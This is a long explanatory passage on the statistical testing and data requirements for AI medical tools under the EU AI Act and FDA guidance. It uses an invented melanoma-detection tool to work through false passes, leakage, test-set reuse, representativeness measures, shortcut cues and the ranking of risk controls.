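The skin-lesion tool has to meet all four criteria. This does not increase the risk of a false pass, because a tool that truly falls short on one criterion still has at most a 5% chance of passing that one. But it does make a good tool less likely to pass. If 179 melanomas divide almost equally between recent and older phones, and the true sensitivity is 0.95 on both, the tool has an 81% chance of meeting the overall criterion and a 77% chance of meeting both that and the two phone criteria. The difference is small because the phone thresholds are lower, at 0.85. With phone thresholds of 0.90, the team would need about twice as many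 melanomas to have similar power for each phone group.

If the company instead wants to approve the tool separately for each group and sell it wherever it passes, each group is another opportunity for a false pass. The usual correction divides the 5% risk by the number of groups. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases this takes for AI systems that answer only when they are confident, with a requirement that 90% of those answers be right. If the true figure is 95%, one group needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of passing. With five groups, each needs 287, and with 50 groups, each needs 450. If the true figure is only 91%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases, so a thin margin again increases the number of cases far more than a long list of groups does.

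Repeated attempts raise the risk of a false pass, just as choosing among ten clinics did. Suppose a company develops five versions of its tool, each with a true sensitivity exactly at the threshold, and tests each on fresh data. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%.

If the company reports only the version that passed, the evidence will look stronger than it is. The same is true if the company checks the bound after every batch of photographs and stops at the first pass.

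A company that expects to need five attempts could allow a 1% risk of a false pass on each. It would then need 287 melanomas per attempt, for the same reason that Priye and colleagues need 287 per group. This works only if the company fixes the number of attempts in advance. Retesting after a real improvement is reasonable, and forbidding it would leave patients with worse tools. But the report should list every formal attempt, including failed ones.

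### Leakage of test data into training

A large test is little help if there is leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the model, or the people building it, and raises the test score without improving performance on new cases. The most obvious form is a photograph that appears in both the training and test data. Leakage is easier to overlook when the two sets contain different photographs of the same patient.

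Suppose half of the 200 test melanomas belong to patients whose photographs are also in the training data. The tool detects all 100 of those and 88 of the other 100. Its total of 188 is just enough to pass, though its sensitivity on new patients is probably about 0.88. The binomial calculation is correct for this mixture of familiar and new patients, but doctors will use the tool on new patients.

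Such mistakes have been common in research. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars, in which complex models had appeared to beat much older statistical methods by a wide margin. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. Leakage can therefore get past authors and reviewers in many fields, but the survey does not measure the share of all studies affected, because it started from papers in which someone had already found a problem.

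Inspectors check whether test data stayed unseen. Alstrup (2021), in *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications*, a draft list from the Danish Medicines Agency, asks companies for evidence that no test data was used to train or tune the model, or came from the same subjects as the data that was. Alstrup also asks when the company separated the test data, and treats scores that climb from 70% to 80% to 90% over successive test cycles as a possible warning sign. Draft Annex 22 has separate rules for keeping test data independent.

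For the skin-lesion tool, the company should divide the data by patient into development and test sets before anyone trains a model, and search for duplicates across the two sets. Someone outside the development team should hold the test photographs and their answers, and record each time anyone opens them or runs the tool on them. The developers need to know whether the tool passed, but if they also see which melanomas it missed, they will work on those, and the photographs will become development data. The company can still learn a great deal from them, but it needs new photographs for the next formal test.

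### Reusing a test set

New test data is expensive, so teams often reuse the same set. In theory, this can badly inflate scores even if nobody trains on the set. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015) with artificial data whose correct answers were random, so no method could truly do better than chance. An analyst who repeatedly checked the test data while choosing which variables to use could still build a model that scored well above chance on it. Their remedy was an algorithm that adds noise and limits how much each check reveals.

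The evidence from real benchmarks is more reassuring. By 2019, researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers against the public test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two large collections of labelled pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets using the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models that had done best on the old sets generally did best on the new ones, and improvements on the old sets corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. If accuracy had fallen because researchers had adapted their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

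This is reassuring for ranking models but less helpful for acceptance tests, which depend on the score itself being right. A drop of 11 points would turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure, whether reuse or harder images had caused it. The benchmarks were also large, and a test with 179 melanomas and a pass mark of 168 is much easier to pass by luck because a few cases can change the result.

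More recent work has found that choosing and evaluating on the same data can greatly reduce a method's benefit. Priye and colleagues looked for the best way to combine small groups so that more of a system's answers could be certified. In simulations where their planner had the true error rates, it increased the certified share of all cases by 15.7 percentage points over a simple baseline. When it estimated the rates and chose the best grouping from the same data, the gain was only 0.5 points. Using one part of the data to propose groupings and another to choose among them raised the gain to 6 points, although the gain was smaller against stronger baselines.

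Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, found something similar for a system that proposes diagnoses and sends doubtful cases to doctors. They had to decide how confident the system should be before a hospital accepted its diagnosis without review. When they searched the calibration cases for the cutoff that accepted the most cases, the system missed its target much more often on new cases, so they fixed the accepted share at 50% in advance.

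A team can choose among several versions and still have unseen data for the final test if it keeps three sets of data. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses one set to generate candidate instructions for a model, a second to choose and certify one of them, and a third only for the final evaluation. The skin-lesion team could likewise compare any number of versions on the second set and then test one on the third.

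### Proposals for statistical certification

Several papers from 2026 propose basing formal certificates on confidence bounds. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of small input changes that a system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then test the system against both.

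The best part of the proposal is that an authority sets the limit, so a provider could no longer choose a lenient one for itself. The test is less convincing. The developer takes a sample of images that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each. For every copy, they record the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer, then fit a bell curve to estimate how often the system would choose that answer. They average the results over the images and add a margin for sampling error.

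The method starts with cases the system answers correctly, so it leaves out those the system gets wrong. A skin-lesion tool that missed half of all melanomas could get a perfect result if small changes never altered its answers on the other half. This robustness is useful, since a slight change in lighting should not turn "refer" into "do not refer". But a new patient's lesion differs from earlier ones by more than a slight alteration, so the certificate cannot replace measuring sensitivity on new patients.

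The numerical target is also unattainable. For an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl apply aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour to a failure probability estimated from images, without converting hours into images. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can be from its true value. A margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and that the bell-curve assumption sometimes fails. In one language-model test where it failed, the estimate was 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters near 94%, but it is more than a million times the proposed limit.

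Qiu and colleagues set a more modest target and tested it on patient records. A hospital would accept diagnoses without review only if the lower bound on their accuracy reached 95%. They randomly split each collection of cases in two 200 times, using one part to decide whether to certify the system and the other to check the result. On two collections of emergency cases, the certified system missed the target in 0% of the splits for one collection and 3.5% for the other. On a harder collection covering many specialties, the procedure certified nothing, even with a target of 90%, so every case went to doctors.

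With a 98% target and 300 calibration cases, the procedure sent every case to doctors in more than 85% of the divisions, even though about 99% of the accepted diagnoses were correct in both collections with at least one version of the system. The zero-failure rule explains most of this. Only half of the 300 cases count, and showing 98% accuracy takes 149 correct answers without an error. A system that is right 98.9% of the time does that in about one test in five. The low false-pass rates are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how often the procedure would go wrong at another hospital, because the 200 divisions reused the same patients.

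Small samples are also a weakness of *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026). The paper evaluates software that estimates the free space on oil-platform decks. The software had to be right for at least 70% of images and was right for 35 of 42. Bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the test results to see how much the score varies, gave a range of 71% to 93%. The exact one-sided lower bound is also about 71%, so the pass holds up if the images were independent. But experts had judged the images representative, which is weaker than drawing them at random, and the errors occurred in images with shadows, fog or containers the colour of the deck, so a foggier month could reverse the result. Bootstrapping also fails when a system makes no errors, because every new sample is then perfect and the range shrinks to a single value, 100%.

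Other proposals address the cost of marking answers. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a judge to mark a large test set, and a smaller set marked by people to estimate how often the judge is wrong. If the judge flags 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, a true failure rate of 25% appears as 0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.25 = 30%. The test then further lowers the highest failure rate that counts as a pass, to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

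That uncertainty can be large. If this judge marks 10,000 answers and people mark 100, about 98% of the variance comes from the 100 human-marked answers under their formula, so marking another 10,000 with the same judge would hardly help. The result is roughly as precise as a test with 130 human-marked answers and no judge. A better judge would help more, and Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which using one beats human marking alone.

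These guarantees apply only to cases from the same source as the test cases. Priye and colleagues studied a system that sorts users' requests and found that when requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell to 75%. Adjusting for the exact new proportions restored that share to 94%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

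## Checking training and test data against real-world conditions

Suppose the skin-lesion tool finds 190 of the 200 melanomas in its test, which is enough to pass the overall sensitivity criterion. The company then sorts the melanomas by the phone that took the photograph.

| Phone | Melanomas | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 190 | 182 | 95.8% |
| Older | 10 | 8 | 80.0% |
| All | 200 | 190 | 95.0% |

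Only 5% of these melanomas come from older phones. If half of the melanomas in general practice do, the same two rates give a sensitivity of

0.5 × 0.958 + 0.5 × 0.800 ≈ 0.88,

which is below the threshold of 0.90. The confidence bound gave no warning, because it allows for chance only within the mix of phones that the company happened to test.

The company has not shown that the tool is bad on older phones either. Detecting eight out of ten melanomas gives a lower bound on sensitivity of about 0.49 and an upper bound, calculated the same way, of about 0.96. If the rate on recent phones is right, the sensitivity in general practice could be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.96, so ten melanomas are too few to settle the question. The company's separate criterion for older phones would block the release at this point, but the company would not have that criterion if nobody had thought of phones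 when writing the criteria.

Splitting the data more carefully would not have helped. Teams commonly divide one collection into training and test sets with matching proportions. If 5% of the collection comes from older phones, so does 5% of each set. The tool learns little about older phones, and the test contains too few of them to reveal this weakness. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) explains that when training and test data are incomplete in the same way, a model seems better at handling new cases than it is. This can happen without any leakage. To detect it, the company needs a description of real conditions from outside its own collection.

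### What Article 10 requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the consolidated text of the AI Act's rules on data. Training and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also be as complete as possible for the intended purpose and have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under paragraph 4, the data must also reflect the setting where the system will be used, as far as the intended purpose requires, so data for a tool used in rural French practices should reflect those practices.

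The provider can meet these requirements with a combination of data sets, so the skin-lesion company could keep its collection and add a second one from older phones. Paragraph 2 requires providers to look for biases and gaps in the data and to work out how to address them. If a system involves no training, these duties apply only to its test data.

The article does not define how close a match must be to count as "sufficiently representative". As with performance thresholds, the provider has to choose a limit and justify it.

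### Describing real conditions

The team first lists the conditions that could change how well the tool works. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US medical device regulator, gives a useful starting list that includes the severity and subtype of the disease, patients' age, sex and race, the equipment that collects the data, and the sites. For the skin-lesion tool, the list would include the phone, the lighting, the patient's skin tone, the part of the body and the type of melanoma.

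The team then needs to know how common each condition is. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) ranks the sources a developer can use to find out. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, who work mainly at the German Aerospace Center, wrote this procedure because European aviation guidance asks for representative data without explaining how to show that data are representative. A developer uses real-world data if they exist, and otherwise a representative simulation. Failing that, the developer can assume a physically plausible distribution, or rely on experts and existing standards. If none of these is available, the developer marks the condition as undefined and investigates further. The developer records the source and reasoning in every case.

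The skin-lesion company could survey a random sample of the practices that will use the tool. If 50 of 100 surveyed practices use older phones, the 95% range for the share of all practices that do is about 40% to 60%. At the two rates above, this corresponds to an overall sensitivity between 86% and 89%, so the survey's uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict. But the survey counts practices, while overall sensitivity depends on the share of *melanomas* photographed on older phones. If practices with older phones also have older patients, who get more melanomas, that share will be above half.

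FDA says that test data should generally come from multiple sites that played no part in development. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Three sites can still miss a common difference between practices. If half of all practices use older phones, three practices chosen at random will all use recent ones one time in eight.

The last step before looking at the data is to decide how large a gap counts as a failure. With two groups, the effect of a wrong mix is simple to calculate:

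change in overall result = gap in share × difference between the groups' results

In the example, the gap is 45 percentage points and the difference in sensitivity is 15.8 points. Their product is 7.1 points, which is the fall from 95.0% to 87.9%. A gap of 5 points would change the result by 0.8 points. The company could therefore require the share of older phones in its test data to be within 5 points of the share in general practice. If it sets this limit before any test, it has to assume a difference between groups, and a pessimistic assumption is safer.

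### Measuring the gap

The chi-square test is a standard way to compare data with known proportions. It sorts the data into categories and compares the observed count in each, O, with the count that the real-world proportions predict, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With two categories, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time if the data came from the real-world mix. The test can therefore detect a gap, but its result depends heavily on the amount of data. The table shows three data sets for a case where the real share of older phones is 50%.

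| Photographs | From older phones | χ² | Significant gap? | Cramér's V | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50.2% | 16 | Yes | 0.004 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 30% | 3.2 | No | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 5% | 162 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The test rejects the first data set, which has an unimportant gap, and accepts the second, which has a serious one. Stefani and colleagues found the same problem in practice. From 1.97 million rows of simulated near-collisions between aircraft, they chose a variable that they knew was almost evenly distributed, as it should have been. The chi-square test rejected it however they divided its range.

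They replaced the test with two measures of the size of the gap. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), where n is the number of cases, so it does not grow just because there are more data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σ P ln(P/Q),

where P is a category's real-world share and Q its share in the data. It reacts strongly when the data contain almost none of something common. If a category is empty, D is infinite, so they treat an empty category as having a share of one in a million.

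Their procedure requires every category to contain at least one case, and then requires both measures to be within limits fixed beforehand. They rate V below 0.10 and D below 0.05 as excellent, and V of at least 0.40 or D of at least 0.50 as a failure. They describe these limits as engineering guidance. The second row of the table shows how arbitrary the limits are, since a share of 30% instead of 50% is a failure by V but "good" by D. A limit based on the effect on performance, like the 5-point limit above, is easier to defend.

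The case study also shows that the result of the check depends heavily on how real-world conditions are described. Stefani and colleagues had no operational data, so experts assumed that the difference in altitude between two aircraft followed a broad bell curve. The simulated encounters covered 93% of the permitted range of altitudes, but in most of them the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in altitude, and D was 1.04, a clear failure. The researchers acknowledge that real encounters also concentrate at small differences in altitude, so the assumed curve may partly explain the failure.

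V for the same data was only 0.17, or "good", which looks too lenient. By the formula above, a V of 0.17 would mean that moving less than 9% of the data could produce a perfect match, which is hard to believe when the data is bunched near zero and the target is spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. Their discussion mentions also dividing by the degrees of freedom. With 100 categories, that would make V about ten times smaller, which probably explains the rating. A team that copies the limits should also record the exact formula.

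Measures of size solve the problem of too much data but not the problem of too little, because V is uncertain in a small sample. The company can solve both problems by requiring the whole 95% confidence interval for the share of older phones to be within its tolerance of 45% to 55%. A sample with 510 older-phone photographs out of 1,000 has an interval of about 48% to 54%, so it passes. The million photographs in the table also pass. A sample with six out of 20 has an interval of 12% to 54%, so the company has to collect more data before claiming a match.

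### Training a classifier to tell two data sets apart

These comparisons work only for conditions that the team has thought of and recorded. Another method, which needs no list of conditions, is to mix equal numbers of photographs from the team's own collection and from general practice, then train a classifier to predict which source each came from. David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab examined this method in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2017). If the two sources are identical, the classifier will be right only about half the time on photographs not used in training.

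For the skin-lesion collection, a classifier could often identify a photo's source from the phone's age alone. If it answered "collection" for every recent phone and "practice" for every older one, it would be right for 95% of the collection's photos and 50% of the practice's, or 72.5% overall.

The amount of data also matters here. With 100,000 held-out photographs, an accuracy of 50.3% is statistically significant, though the difference is probably trivial. With 50 photographs, the classifier must get 32 right to reach significance, and one whose true accuracy is 60% will fall short about two times in three. An accuracy near 50% may also mean only that the classifier is weak. A very high accuracy may not indicate a problem, since the classifier might be using a harmless difference, such as how each site compresses its images. The method is most useful for prompting a search for the cause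 of a difference. It requires real photographs from general practice, but they do not need diagnoses, so they are much cheaper to collect than test cases.

### A probability model of the operating range

Checking each condition separately can miss differences in how conditions combine. Suppose half the photographs in general practice come from older phones and 20% are blurred, but the blurred share is 30% for older phones and only 10% for the others. The company's training set also has 50% older-phone photographs and 20% blurred photographs, but blur is equally common in photographs from older and other phones.

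| | General practice | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Older phone, blurred | 15% | 10% |
| Older phone, sharp | 35% | 40% |
| Recent phone, blurred | 5% | 10% |
| Recent phone, sharp | 45% | 40% |

Each condition matches exactly on its own, but the training set has a third fewer blurred photographs from older phones than it should, and these may be the hardest kind. With 1,000 photographs, a chi-square test on the four combinations gives about 79, far above the limit of 7.8.

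With dozens of conditions, there are too many combinations to write down a probability for each. Wiesbrock proposes using a "probabilistically extended ontology" instead. An ontology is a structured list of everything that can occur in the operating range, with its possible properties. For a train that detects obstacles, it includes the track, signals, weather, roads and vehicles. The developer divides each property into classes, such as weak or strong wind, and specifies how common each class is overall. The developer then uses simple functions with few parameters to describe how properties depend on each other, such as how temperature depends on the season. An algorithm combines this information into a Bayesian network, a model it can use to calculate the probability of any combination.

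In principle, the developer keeps subdividing until the system is equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class. Wiesbrock admits this can hardly be done systematically and recommends making the model as fine as practical.

To test the training data, the team takes a random sample, assigns each item to one of the model's classes, and uses a classical test such as chi-square to check whether the proportions fit the model. Such detailed labelling is slow, so the team can merge classes for a rougher comparison. In the example above, merging blurred and sharp photographs would hide the problem completely, so the test plan should state which classes to merge. Wiesbrock covers this use only briefly, without a worked example, and has so far tried the wider approach only in an exploratory railway project.

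The main benefit may be that customers, developers and auditors can read the model and dispute its numbers. The danger is that a detailed model looks authoritative even when its numbers are guesses. The test only shows whether the data match the model, so somebody still has to check the model against real-world conditions.

### Reweighting existing results

The same model can correct the results of a test that had the wrong mix. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers would have reported this figure if they had weighted their results accordingly. The general formula is

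overall result = Σ (real-world share of a class × result in that class)

The figure of 0.88 for the skin-lesion tool was calculated by applying this formula to the two kinds of phone. The correction removes the bias from the wrong mix of phones but increases the uncertainty, because the ten melanomas from older phones determine half the result and account for about 99% of its variance. The 200 melanomas are then only about as informative as 26 drawn at random from general practice. If the test had included no melanomas from older phones, no weighting could have corrected the bias.

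Reweighting also assumes that the cases within each class resemble those in real use. If the ten older-phone photographs all came from one well-lit clinic, they may not be representative of photographs taken with older phones elsewhere.

### When to collect more rare cases than occur in practice

People argue about the word "representative" partly because it has several meanings. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) recounts six that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified. One is a miniature of the population, with every group in its actual proportion. Another is coverage, which means that every relevant group is present, even if the proportions have to differ from those in the population.

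A training set that matches real-world proportions works poorly when something important is rare. A tool cannot learn much from the two or three nail melanomas in a typical 200 photographs, so the company is right to collect more. But it should choose the cutoff for "refer" on data with real-world proportions, because a tool trained on a collection that is one-fifth melanoma will tend to overestimate the risk. Repeating the same few photographs many times gives them more weight in training but adds no new information.

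Oversampling is also right in a test, as long as the team reports the rare cases separately or reweights them. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends the same and warns against treating the overall score of an enriched data set as typical of the general population. For example, even if the real split turned out to be 80 to 20, the company could collect 100 melanomas from each kind of phone to get a useful result for both.

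Morales-Forero and colleagues argue that natural proportions are not enough, using an example from dermatology. HAM10000 is a popular collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images from Austria and Australia. It does not record skin tone, but the researchers estimate its ratio of lighter to darker skin at about 20 to 1, close to the 22 to 1 they cite for the source population. They trained five image classifiers on it and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, 107 of lighter skin and 58 of darker skin.

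The largest difference was in precision, which for one classifier, ResNet50, was 90% for lighter skin and 48% for darker skin. The paper interprets this as a danger of missed cancers, but low precision means that many positive results are false alarms. Most of the gap arises because precision falls when a condition is rarer, and about 74% of the lighter-skin lesions in the test were malignant, against 33% of the darker-skin ones. If 74% of the darker-skin lesions had been malignant, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of about 85%.

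Sensitivity is a fairer comparison. ResNet50 found 70 of 79 malignant lesions on lighter skin and 15 of 19 on darker skin, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another of the five classifiers did slightly better on darker skin. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these classifiers miss more cancers on darker skin, though 19 malignant lesions are too few to rule out that possibility. The argument about proportions is still sound, because one image in 21 may be too few for a classifier to learn from, whatever the proportion in the population.

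One proposal is to judge representativeness by results, requiring each group's score to be within a preset tolerance of the overall score. This is a useful extra check, but it needs enough cases in every group, and a tool that was equally bad for everyone would pass.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Data can match the real world in every proportion and still contain wrong answers. Article 10(2)(d) covers this by requiring providers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

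In a well-known case, US hospitals chose patients for extra care using a commercial algorithm that predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients.

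The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against cost records would have revealed no problem. Checking the proportion of each group in the data would not have revealed one either, since these were the hospital's own patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, the excess of illness among Black patients fell by 84%.

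The skin-lesion company would make a similar mistake if it used general practitioners' referral decisions as the correct answers. In the invented figures, general practitioners refer 160 of 200 melanomas. A tool that copied their decisions perfectly would have a measured sensitivity of 100% but would miss 40 melanomas.

Tissue examinations are a better reference standard, but a test limited to lesions with a tissue result leaves out most of the melanomas that doctors did not refer, which are probably the hardest to recognise. This is another reason to follow up patients doctors sent home. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how they handled unclear or missing results. If clinicians supplied the answers, it also asks how many took part, what information they had and how often they disagreed.

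### Misleading cues

A model can also learn to detect something that happens to accompany the disease in the data. FDA gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler, which fits the invented tool. Suppose that specialists place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so that 80% of the melanoma photographs and 10% of the others contain one. A tool that detected only rulers would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In general practice, where nobody uses a ruler, it would find no melanomas.

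The classic evidence comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), in which John Zech and colleagues used about 158,000 X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai, in New York, but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A neural network identified which of these two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia, where AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A model trained on images from both systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but 0.82 on images from the third, in Indiana.

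The problem was more extreme in hurried efforts to detect COVID-19. Many researchers combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their models had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The models relied partly on the position of the patient's shoulders and on the letters that staff place on an X-ray to mark left and right.

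A check of overall proportions would not find the ruler, because the harm comes from its association with melanoma. The company should check whether features unrelated to the disease, such as rulers, pen marks, the clinic, the phone and the date, differ between melanomas and other lesions. It can then break the association, for example by cropping out the ruler and running the same photographs again. If "refer" often changes to "do not refer", the tool was using the ruler. Test data from new sites help only if those sites don't have the same association. FDA warns that misleading cues are particularly hard to identify when they occur in both the development and test data.

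### Synthetic data

Developers can also generate images to fill a gap in the data. A simulator can be a good source of dangerous situations, such as a person on a railway track. In the railway project that Wiesbrock describes, the team sampled abstract scenes from the model and rendered them as images.

The results are less convincing when nobody has enough data on what the rare case looks like. Morales-Forero and colleagues considered artificially darkening the skin in HAM10000 images and decided against it. Darker skin differs in texture and pigmentation, and lesions can look different on it, so darkened images might have taught the models to recognise the alteration. The same objection applies to a generator trained on the skin-lesion company's collection. It could produce 10,000 melanoma images that look as if they were taken on an older phone, but all of them would be based on a handful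 of real ones. If the company counted the 10,000 as independent test cases, it would get a very narrow confidence interval around an estimate that could be wrong.

In its draft, FDA accepts synthetic data in principle but asks manufacturers to explain comprehensively how they generated the data and why the data are fit for the purpose. For the skin-lesion tool, a good explanation would include a comparison with real photographs from older phones, so the company would still have to collect those photographs.

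### What manufacturers publish about their data

Doctors and hospitals can rarely make these checks themselves, because manufacturers publish little about their data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries for 691 AI devices that FDA had cleared by July 2023 and found that 95.5% did not report the demographics of the people studied. Reporting has improved somewhat since. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity.

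Journal articles contain more detail, but seldom the results for each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Of the studies, 392 included the number of patients by sex, age group or race. Only 77 included both the numbers and the product's performance for at least one of these categories, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to include results by group.

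Without those results, an average can hide a great deal. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the worst result that a group could have:

lowest possible result = 1 − (1 − overall result) / group's share of the cases

One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of patients in a typical study of it, so its sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. The average gives less information about smaller groups. The skin-lesion tool had an overall sensitivity of 95%, but only 5% of the melanomas were from older phones. Its sensitivity for those could have been zero, because the ten melanomas it missed could have been the ten from older phones.

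The manufacturers may have done more than they published. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* notes that FDA receives detailed information on development and testing, but only part of it reaches the public because of legal and confidentiality limits. A hospital that wants to know how many older phones or dark-skinned patients were in a test may therefore have to ask the manufacturer before buying.

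## Using tests to choose risk controls

The skin-lesion company now wants its tool to miss fewer melanomas. It goes back to its development data, which include 10,000 photographs from general practice. The current version misses 10 of the 200 melanomas among them and wrongly refers 2,744 people.

Ten misses in 10,000 lesions is below the company's limit of 20. But the AI Act also requires providers to reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, so the company still has to look for improvements.

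### Tracing failures to a cause

The team starts by looking for what the missed melanomas have in common. Five of the ten scored just below the cut-off for a "refer" result. The other five scored well below it, and three of those have almost no pigment.

A feature of the missed melanomas can plausibly explain the misses only if it is less common among the melanomas that the tool found. Nine of the 200 melanomas have almost no pigment. The tool misses three of these nine but only seven of the other 191, so the lack of pigment probably contributes to the misses. Blur probably doesn't, because two of the ten missed melanomas and 38 of the 190 found are in blurred photographs, which is 20% of each group. A check that refuses blurred photographs would therefore do little to reduce this version's misses. The team can test that conclusion by blurring some sharp photographs and running the tool on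 them again.

These findings suggest several controls:

- train the tool on more melanomas with little pigment
- lower the cut-off, so that the tool refers the five near misses
- let the tool answer "undecided" near the cut-off and send those photographs to a dermatologist
- warn doctors that the tool is unreliable on lesions with little pigment.

### The order of preference in the AI Act

Article 9(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, ranks such measures. Providers first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. They then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks they cannot eliminate. They also give the organisations that use the system the information the Act requires, and training where appropriate.

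New training data and a lower cut-off change the tool itself, so they come first. Involving the dermatologist is a mitigation measure and comes second, and the warning is information and comes third. Under this ranking, a company cannot rely on a warning, which costs almost nothing, when it could have fixed the tool. The wording of the first step refers to technical feasibility but not cost, so expense is a weak excuse for skipping it.

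A design change can be the wrong choice if it creates a new risk, because the overall residual risk must also be acceptable. Providers must also consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of users. For example, a general practitioner who has rarely seen a melanoma without pigment may not know which lesions a warning about such melanomas applies to.

The draft CEN-CENELEC risk management standard follows a similar order. It covers testing before the hierarchy of controls, and then verifying the controls and evaluating the residual risk.

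### Testing with and without each control

Collecting more photographs of melanomas with little pigment will take months, so the company plans to do that for the next version. It can test the lower cut-off and the "undecided" answer now. The team runs the same 10,000 photographs through the tool as it is and then with each control, changing nothing else. The tool answers "undecided" for 500 photographs, and a dermatologist decides whether to refer those patients.

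| | Melanomas missed | Wrong referrals | Specificity | Photographs for the dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 10 | 2,744 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Lower cut-off | 5 | 3,724 | 0.62 | 0 |
| "Undecided" answer | 6 | 2,744 | 0.72 | 500 |

The lower cut-off misses the fewest melanomas but causes 980 more wrong referrals, or 196 for each additional melanoma it finds. People who weigh the two errors differently would disagree about whether the extra detections justify the extra referrals. The team doesn't have to settle that disagreement, because the cut-off's specificity of 0.62 is below the required minimum of 0.70. That minimum reflects the clinics' capacity of about 3,150 people, and the tool would refer 3,919. Patients with melanoma would then wait longer, which could cancel some of the benefit.

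With the "undecided" answer, the dermatologist recognises four of the five near misses. Wrong referrals stay at 2,744 because the dermatologist clears as many harmless lesions as they newly refer. The residual risk is six missed melanomas per 10,000 lesions. For five of these, the tool gives a confident wrong answer, so the dermatologist never sees them. The control also requires someone to read 500 more photographs, and those patients wait for an answer they would otherwise have had at once. The test plan should cap the share of undecided answers, since a tool that always answered "undecided" would leave all the work to the dermatologist.

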